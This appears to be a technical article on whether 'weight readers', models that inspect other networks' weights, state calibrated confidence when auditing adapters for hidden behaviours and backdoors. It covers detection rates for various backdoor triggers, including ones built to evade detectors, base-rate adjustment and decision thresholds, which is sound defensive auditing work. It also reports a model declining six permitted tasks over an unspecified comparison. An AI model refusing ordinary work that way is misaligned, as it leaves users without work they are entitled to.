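Lee and Lee (2026) criticise RLCR for losing accuracy and for staying overconfident on unfamiliar questions. Their method, *RL-ARC*, has the model give one confidence for its reasoning, r, and another for its answer, c. The reward is RLCR's reward minus a penalty proportional to (c − r)² when the answer is right and to r² when it is wrong. On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy in mathematics was 56.9% with the correctness reward, 54.8% with RLCR and 56.5% with RL-ARC. On other subjects, the ECE was 0.50 with the correctness reward, 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16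 with RL-ARC.

But the extra penalty makes the reward improper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model that chose r and c to maximise its reward would state a confidence of p/(1 + p(1 − p)) in its answer, where p is the true chance that the answer is correct. When p is 50%, it would state 40%. Lowering stated confidence helps an overconfident model, so some of the reduction in ECE may come from this bias. The same bias would make a calibrated model underconfident.

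Auditors who use a commercial model usually can't train it this way. Fang and colleagues instead put a scored history of the model's earlier answers into the prompt and asked it to reason step by step. Across four models, the average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130. Step-by-step reasoning alone brought it to 0.166, so the history contributed only a small part of the improvement. Reasoning alone also gave a slightly better AUROC (0.692, against 0.677 with the history).

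### What the Imprint Reader learned from empty updates

The Imprint Reader is the closest thing to a weight reader trained to express doubt. Each training batch has 64 weight updates: 24 carry a new fact, 24 carry a new behaviour, eight are all zeros and eight are random noise. Each update is added to the reader's own weights. The reader learns to describe the new fact or behaviour, and to answer that there is nothing to report when the update is zeros or noise.

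The reader quickly learned the empty and random cases, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the fixed, repetitive answers in those cases, but real updates remained hard. In tests on 100 new updates of each kind, with 100 attempts at each update, the success rate was 16% for behaviours and 2% for facts. A description counted as a success only if it contained the complete claim.

These figures, known as Pass@100, only loosely limit how confident a reader should be in a single description. If 16 of 100 behaviours had at least one correct description, between 16 and 1,600 of the 10,000 descriptions were correct. A calibrated reader's average confidence would therefore be between 0.16% and 16% for behaviours, and between 0.02% and 2% for facts.

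Learning to report "nothing here" doesn't give a reader calibrated confidence. An empty update leaves the reader unchanged, and random noise probably looks quite unlike the result of training, so the reader can pass both tests by detecting whether any training took place. Most of its errors are on updates that contain something it can't decode. It was always trained to give the full description of those updates, however little it could make out, and never to say "there is a change, but I can't tell what it is".

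A comparison by Chen and colleagues fits this account. Adding a real update made the tokens of a correct description about 10% more likely than adding no update, even when the update belonged to a different behaviour. The reader seems to have learned, in part, to detect a real update and start describing.

Damani and colleagues tested a similar all-or-nothing approach on question answering, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. That reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. When they asked the trained model for confidence numbers, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, hardly better than the 0.37 without the "I don't know" option.

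A reader would probably learn more from intermediate cases. Researchers could create these by stopping some fine-tunes early or mixing in a second, unrelated change, much as RLCR's training removed one or both paragraphs. The 495 behaviours that Chen and colleagues dropped because the models hadn't fully learned them might also be useful, if the labels described what each model does rather than what its training examples were meant to teach.

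### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

Recalibration adjusts the reader's stated confidences using a function fitted on graded claims, without changing the reader itself. The two simplest functions work on the log-odds of the stated confidence c, L = ln(c/(1 − c)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds L by a single number T. If claims given 90% are true only 60% of the time, L has to fall from 2.2 to 0.41, so T is about 5.4. The same T turns 99% into 70%. Temperature scaling leaves 50% unchanged and can't move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other, which is a serious limitation for readers that are usually wrong. The Gemma-2-9B oracle almost always gave "100" as its confidence, and temperature scaling left it with an ECE of 0.455 even on the random split.

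**Platt scaling** replaces L with aL + b, where the added constant b can shift every stated confidence up or down. With a = 1 and b = −2.2, a stated 90% becomes 50% and a stated 50% becomes 10%. Platt scaling lowered the ECE to 0.013 on the same oracle.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that accuracy should never fall as stated confidence rises. It sorts the claims by confidence and merges neighbouring levels whose accuracies are in the wrong order. Suppose there are 100 claims at each of three confidence levels, 60%, 70% and 80%, and their accuracies are 30%, 20% and 50%. The first two are out of order, so the method merges those levels and assigns 25% to both. The top level becomes 50%.

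None of these functions can rank a claim above one that the reader rated higher, assuming a is positive. Temperature and Platt scaling leave the AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression can at most turn a wrongly ordered pair into a tie. Platt scaling gave the Gemma-2-9B oracle an excellent ECE of 0.013 by in effect replacing "100" with the oracle's average accuracy, but the AUROC was still 0.50.

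### How many labelled networks recalibration needs

More answers about the same networks don't help recalibration much, because networks differ so much in difficulty. The Qwen3-8B oracle's accuracy ranged from 12% for the secret word "rock" to 83% for "moon", with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across words. The average accuracy over n words has a standard error of about 21/√n points, which is 9 points for five words, 7 for ten and 2 for 100. If weight readers vary as much from network to network, temperature or Platt scaling needs about 100 labelled networks to get the overall level of confidence right. Isotonic regression estimates many levels separately and could need several hundred or more. These are rough estimates from the standard error, and nobody seems to have tested them on weight readers.

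Recalibration can make calibration worse when it is fitted on too few networks. Agreement among 20 answers from the Qwen3-8B oracle had an ECE of 0.061 on the ten test words before recalibration. Platt scaling fitted on the other ten words raised the ECE to 0.094 because those words were easier. Temperature scaling, which is less able to match the average accuracy on the fitting words, lowered it to 0.033.

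Torrielli and colleagues needed only five labelled words to tune the sampling temperature, but they had just one number to choose, and each word supplied 300 combinations of prompt and question. The exact temperature also didn't matter much. On Gemma-3-27B, the average ECE was 0.135 with the default temperature, 0.124 after tuning on five words and 0.117 with the best temperature. A weight reader has only one update to read per network, so five networks would provide less information.

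Unlike temperature scaling, changing the sampling temperature produces new answers, so it can change the order of the confidences. On Gemma-2-9B, raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 increased the AUROC of agreement from 0.617 to 0.748.

Recalibration can also improve discrimination if the function uses more than the stated confidence. If the reader usually gets triggers wrong, fitting separate functions for behaviours and triggers would lower the confidence assigned to triggers, changing the order of claims across the whole record. A second model that examines each answer can use much more information, but what it learns may not transfer. In Lee and Lee's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a separate estimator had an AUROC of 0.72 on mathematics, compared with 0.60 for RL-ARC, but 0.51 on other subjects, compared with 0.54 for RL-ARC.

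## What a stated confidence justifies

Suppose a reader was well calibrated in a test on networks it had never seen, and it now gives 80% confidence that an adapter from an unknown source "promotes products". The test supports that number only if the new adapter resembles the networks in the test. Calibration is specific to a reader, a kind of claim and a population of networks, and it can fail when any of these changes.

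The population can change in ways that are hard to notice. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, studied adapters that replace skill documents, which are written instructions that teach a model how to do a class of tasks. Their Executing Writer attaches such an adapter to its base model, along with a second adapter trained to make the combined model write out the document. They tested it on two sets of adapters for the same 41 skills, with the same base model and rank. They trained one set to recite the documents, and 94% of the prose instructions the writer produced from it were in the originals. They trained the other set only on answers that the documents had shaped, which they say is the more common case in practice. For that set the figure was 20%, not far above the 14% they got by attaching the wrong adapter. A reader that stated 94% confidence in each instruction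 would have been calibrated on the first set and 74 points overconfident on the second.

### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

The simplest change is in how common the behaviour is. At one threshold on their anomaly score, Kabra and colleagues caught 94% of backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. If b is the share of networks that have a backdoor, the probability that a flagged network has one is

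0.94b / (0.94b + 0.20(1 − b)).

If 100 of 10,000 networks had backdoors, the reader would flag 94 of those 100 and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean networks. Only 94 of the 2,074 flags, about 4.5%, would be correct.

| Base rate of backdoors | Probability after a flag | Probability after no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 7% |
| 10% | 34% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.008% |

The reader has the same detection and false-alarm rates in every row, so a flag always multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.94/0.20, or 4.7. The odds after a flag therefore depend on the odds before it. Half of the networks in the researchers' test had backdoors, but an auditor checking adapters from a public website would presumably expect far fewer.

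The error rates are themselves uncertain. Each test set had 50 clean networks, and ten wrong flags out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate from 11% to 33%. At a base rate of 1%, the probability that a flagged network is not clean would be between 3% and 8%.

### Adjusting a probability for a new base rate

The same reasoning works for a stated probability. The odds of a claim are p/(1 − p), so 80% is odds of 4. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give a correction for medical classifiers that amounts to

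adjusted odds = stated odds × (odds at the new base rate) / (odds at the test's base rate).

If half of the test networks had the behaviour, the base odds in the test were 1. At a new base rate of 1%, the base odds are 1/99, so the stated odds of 4 (80% confidence) become 4/99, a probability of 3.9%.

| Stated, in a half-and-half test | At a base rate of 10% | At a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
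| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 80% | 31% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 68% | 16% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% |

When a field has several possible answers, we multiply each answer's probability by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The customer-service record gave 80% to "promotes products" and 10% to "nothing found", leaving 10% for everything else. Suppose half of the test adapters had no added behaviour, but 95% of the adapters in circulation have none, and each added behaviour is rarer by the same factor. The multiplier is then 1.9 for "nothing found" and 0.1 for the rest. After rescaling, "promotes products" falls to 29%, and "nothing found" rises to 68% and becomes the most likely answer.

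*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier becomes miscalibrated when the base rate changes, and that this correction restores its calibration. The correction requires stated probabilities that were calibrated at the old base rate.

The adjustment also assumes that nothing else has changed. Networks with the behaviour must look the way they did in the test, and so must networks without it. Statisticians call this label shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes it from other changes, such as a change in the mix of inputs or in how the inputs relate to the truth, which this formula doesn't correct. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives a partial check. Under label shift, the AUROC stays the same, so a real difference in AUROC between two populations means that adjusting the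 base rate isn't enough. (An unchanged AUROC doesn't prove that it is.)

Weight Oracles fail this check when the attack changes. The 94% detection rate and 20% false-flag rate come from backdoors triggered by a word in the first position, where the AUROC was 0.93. In a more varied test, the AUROC was 0.89 for that attack, 0.82 for backdoors designed to evade statistical detectors, 0.77 for very faint ones and 0.74 for triggers in the last position, which use a different route through the network. If the scores of clean and backdoored networks followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.74 would catch only about 53% of backdoors at the same 20% false-flag rate. A flag would then multiply the odds of a backdoor by 2.7 instead of 4.7. A simpler detector that combined a few statistics of the weights fell much further, from 0.93 on first-position triggers to 0.45 on the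 faint backdoors, slightly below chance.

The hardest part may be choosing the new base rate, since nobody has a good count of hidden behaviours in published adapters, so an auditor can give the adjusted probability for several plausible base rates. The auditor should also avoid adjusting twice. If the prompt states that 1% of networks have backdoors, the reader's answer may already account for that, and the auditor should test its calibration with the same prompt.

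### Whether the evidence came from the weights

A model that reads weights can state calibrated confidence without using the weights, just by knowing how often claims like its own tend to be true. An auditor can use that confidence to judge how likely a claim is, but learns almost nothing from it about a particular adapter.

The usual test is to give the reader another network's weights, keep the question and correct answer fixed, and measure how much less likely the correct answer becomes. The *LoRAcle* card reports this for 181 held-out adapters, using the log score per token of the correct answer, where lower is better.

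| Direction tokens given to the reader | Loss |
|---|---|
| The adapter's own | 1.80 |
| Random numbers | 2.49 |
| Another adapter's | 2.68 |

Each token of the correct answer was on average twice as likely with the adapter's own direction tokens as with random ones (e^0.69), and 2.4 times as likely as with another adapter's (e^0.88). The developers think random input makes the reader fall back on a general guess, while another adapter's tokens mislead it. That seems right, since a reader that ignored its input would have the same loss in all three rows. This suggests that the comparison with random input better measures what the weights contributed, because the comparison with another adapter's tokens also includes the harm done by misleading input. Random input isn't a perfect baseline, though, as it may confuse the reader in ways that a missing input would not.

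The table compares the LoRAcle with Chen and colleagues' Imprint Reader and with the version of the Executing Writer that receives only the adapter. All values are reductions in loss per token.

| Reader | Own weights against another network's | Own weights against none, or random ones |
|---|---|---|
| LoRAcle | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Imprint Reader | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Executing Writer | 3.61 | 1.33 |

For the Imprint Reader, 0.10 of the 0.22 comes from having any real update of the right type, so nearly half of the apparent benefit isn't specific to the network. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the answers differ in length and in how easy they are to guess. The Executing Writer's large values come from adapters made directly from their documents.

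A swap tests only the part of the input that the researcher swaps. Swadha's team also trained a writer that received a learned summary of the adapter's weights, along with keywords and instruction lines that a separate program had looked up from the same weights. It stated 22.7% of the original's key instructions with the right adapter and 22.5% with a wrong one, most likely because the swap replaced the learned summary and left the looked-up text in place. A writer that had only the looked-up text scored 22.3%, and 1.6% when that text came from the wrong adapter. The summary added almost nothing, but the looked-up text still gave the writer evidence from the weights.

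There is also evidence that readers answer from their own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined models that describe another model's activations. On six sets of factual questions, a Llama model trained to read activations and an ordinary copy that saw only the original text were both right 64% of the time on average. In another experiment, the describing model knew facts that the other model didn't, and it tended to answer from its own knowledge.

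How much this matters depends on whether the behaviour can be guessed. Swadha and colleagues had an AI agent run fine-tuned models and write instructions that would make the base model behave the same way. In a household text game, the base model succeeded 65.3% of the time with these instructions and 67.3% with instructions the agent wrote without the adapter. On a task that converts Docker commands into configuration files by arbitrary conventions, the agent scored 21.2% with the right adapter and 0% with a wrong one. A correct description is therefore much better evidence of reading when the behaviour is arbitrary than when it is sensible.

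These results are averages, but an auditor can run a similar test on a single claim. The auditor asks for the reader's confidence in "promotes products" with the audited adapter's weights, then with the weights of, for example, 19 similar adapters that don't promote anything. If the reader gives 80% for the audited adapter and about 78% for the others, the audited adapter's weights contributed very little. If it gives about 20% for the others, those weights raised the odds from 0.25 to 4, a factor of 16. A reader that ignored the weights would rank the audited adapter first only one time in 20. The other adapters should resemble the audited one in everything except the claimed behavior, or the reader could pass the test by detecting some other difference. Completely scrambled weights are a weaker control, and some general-purpose models have given confident answers about those too.

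### Turning a probability into a decision

Whether 4.5% is worth acting on depends on the costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each measured against making the right decision. If the claim has probability p, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and ignoring it has an expected cost of pM. Acting is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + M).

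Suppose a thorough investigation of an adapter costs $2,000 and always finds a backdoor if there is one, while deploying a backdoored adapter costs $100,000. A false alarm wastes $2,000. A miss costs $98,000 more than catching the backdoor, because catching it would have required the $2,000 investigation. The threshold for investigating is 2,000/(2,000 + 98,000), or 2%.

At a base rate of 1%, an adapter chosen at random isn't worth investigating, but one that Weight Oracles flagged is, even though more than 95% of the flags are wrong. The average cost per adapter is $1,000 if none are investigated, $2,000 if all are, and about $475 if only the flagged ones are, including $60 from missed backdoors.

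If the investigation finds only half of the backdoors, it saves half as much, and the threshold for investigating doubles to 4%. A flag that implies a 4.5% probability of a backdoor is then barely above the threshold. The uncertainty in the false-flag rate could change the decision, because it puts the true probability between 3% and 8%.

*Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a medical paper, uses a person's decision threshold to infer how bad they consider one kind of error relative to the other. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, and not otherwise, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Flores and colleagues add that a decision at one threshold needs good calibration only around that threshold. An auditor who acts at 2% needs to know whether the reader's stated confidences of 1% and 5% are accurate, and a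 test made up mostly of claims at 60% to 90% gives hardly any information about that.

### Why repeated readings aren't independent confirmation

An auditor might run the reader three times on the same weights and get the same flag each time. These flags aren't independent, because whatever caused an error in one run will probably cause it in the others. Three independent flags would each multiply the odds by 4.7 and together raise a 1% base rate to 51%. If the repeats always agree, the probability stays at 4.5%, the same as after one flag.

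Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much error a model's repeated answers to a question share. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. For a typical model, about 91% of the variation in error came from the question and was common to all of the model's answers to it. By the formula for clustered answers used earlier, 30 answers from one model carry as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. When the models discussed their answers for three rounds, the spread within a group shrank by 93% but the shared error stayed the same, so the groups looked much more certain without being much more accurate.

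Using different models helps somewhat. In the same study, 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten language models judging which of two answers was better were worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Nobody seems to have measured this for weight readers, but readers built on the same base model and trained on the same adapters would probably share many errors.

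Agreement can still be a useful confidence score, as it was for activation oracles. The auditor tests how often claims with 13 matching answers out of 20 are true, then uses that frequency as a single probability. Counting the 13 answers as 13 pieces of evidence would be a mistake.

### The clinical-network audit

Independent evidence can come from running the network. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) compared running networks with reading their weights. They trained small networks, with 105 to 38,401 weights, on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain to predict death within a month. In some of the data they planted a relationship, such as risk rising once a laboratory value passes 6. Most of these relationships used laboratory values with no medical meaning, so that medical knowledge couldn't help. They also trained a matching pair of networks, one on accurate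 records and one on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients.

GPT-6 Astra examined the networks under three conditions: with the weights in its prompt and no tools, with a calculator that held the weights and could run the network, and with a calculator that returned only the network's predictions. It had to write a simple model that imitated the network. A planted relationship counted as found if its effect in the simple model had the right direction and at least half the right size.

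Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but in only four of six runs on networks of 3,457 weights. With the calculator, it found the relationship in all 39 runs, including those on the largest networks, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Giving Astra only the predictions made no measurable difference.

For the biased network, Astra had to name the affected patients. Its group counted as correct if it had a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.5 with the true group (the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in either). Astra also had to get the direction of the change in risk right and state at least half its true size. For the accurate network, a stated change of 0.5 or more in log-odds counted as a false alarm.

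| Condition | Found the group | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in prompt, one-line instruction | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Weights in prompt, fuller instruction | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Calculator with weights | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Calculator with predictions only | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Script with predictions only, no language model | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Under the one-line instruction, Astra declined all six tasks because the prompt didn't specify what to compare the risks with. The fuller instruction was to choose a sensible comparison and continue. In both of its successes without tools, Astra put the age limit at 70 instead of 65, which gave an overlap of 0.53. Both would have failed if the rule had required an overlap of 0.6, and so would the script. The six calculator runs on the biased network had overlaps of at least 0.99.

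Three runs per condition can't rule out a modest advantage from having the weights. These networks were also easy to test from outside, because they had at most 20 inputs with known ranges and the planted effects changed predictions for many ordinary patients. For networks like these, the audit is good evidence that an auditor who can run the network doesn't need to read its weights. It doesn't show how well either approach would work on a language model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase.

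The audit also found that a description can be true of a network and still mislead. In the networks with nothing planted, Astra listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run, which were real but small irregularities the networks had picked up in training. Three networks trained on resampled versions of the same data had all learned a relationship that wasn't in the simulation, so agreement between networks isn't independent confirmation. High confidence that a network does something doesn't justify high confidence that someone put the behavior there or that it matters.

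### When to run the network

When a claim predicts what a network will do on inputs that the auditor can write, testing it usually takes little effort and is more informative than another reading. In the customer-service record, the claim that the chatbot promotes products when asked about travel had a stated probability of 40%. If the chatbot does so in at least 20% of replies about travel, the chance of seeing no promotion in 20 separate travel conversations is at most 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Twenty conversations without a promotion would therefore lower the claim's probability from 40% to below 1%. A few clear promotions would confirm the claim.

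A test like this is most worthwhile when the auditor is about to do something costly, such as withdrawing a product, or when the network differs from those used to test the reader. It is also needed when the reader states about the same confidence when given other networks' weights. High confidence doesn't justify skipping the test in these cases, because the reader's stated confidence is least reliable then.

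A claim is much harder to test when the trigger is unknown, as with the basketball model's code, and this is where reading weights is most useful. If a reader outputs "basketball, trigger unknown", the auditor knows what to look for, and the search becomes feasible if the reader also recovers the form of the trigger. An auditor who knew that the trigger was a three-digit number after "Your SEP code is" would need to try at most 1,000 codes.

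Current readers only partly do this. *LoRAcles* reports the first non-trivial success at describing triggers that depend on meaning instead of a fixed phrase. A commenter on a forum post about Goel and colleagues' work pointed out that nearly all the triggers in that work share one format, which the adapter might have learned to imitate. The adapter's success with invisible spaces partly answers this objection, but triggers made from ordinary words would be a better test.

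Running the network can also reveal behaviour the auditor didn't expect, if normal use triggers it. Swadha and colleagues trained adapters to follow arbitrary rules in the household game, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. Agents that played the game with the base and adapted models stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions. They didn't need to read the weights, because the trigger appeared in nearly every game the model won. Such agents would probably miss a behaviour that appears only after a secret code, so their failure to find it wouldn't be a good reason to dismiss a reader's warning.

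### What to report beside each number

A confidence number should come with enough information for someone else to judge whether it applies. The entries below are invented and continue the chatbot example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and grading rule | Promotes products: recommends something the user didn't ask about in at least 10% of triggered replies |
| Stated confidence | 80%, written by the reader after its answer |
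| Reader | Name and version, full prompt, tools, number of attempts |
| Test record | 200 held-out customer-service adapters; 31 of 40 claims rated near 80% were true |
| Base rates | No added behaviour in 50% of test adapters; 95% assumed here |
| Adjusted confidence | 29% |
| Same claim with other weights | 6% on average over 19 similar adapters |
| Behavioural test | Not yet run |

The test record should count networks as well as claims, and it should cover the same kind of claim as the one being reported, since accuracy about topics doesn't establish accuracy about triggers. Liu and Yang recommend stating the instruction and tools and counting refusals separately from wrong answers. If the trigger is unknown, the report should say so and list the inputs the auditor tried. Here the adjusted 29% is well above the 2% threshold from the backdoor example, but an unwanted promotion does much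 less harm than a backdoor, so this claim needs its own threshold. If the auditor then runs 20 travel conversations and the chatbot promotes something in seven of them, that count belongs in the last row, because it supports the claim without relying on the reader.
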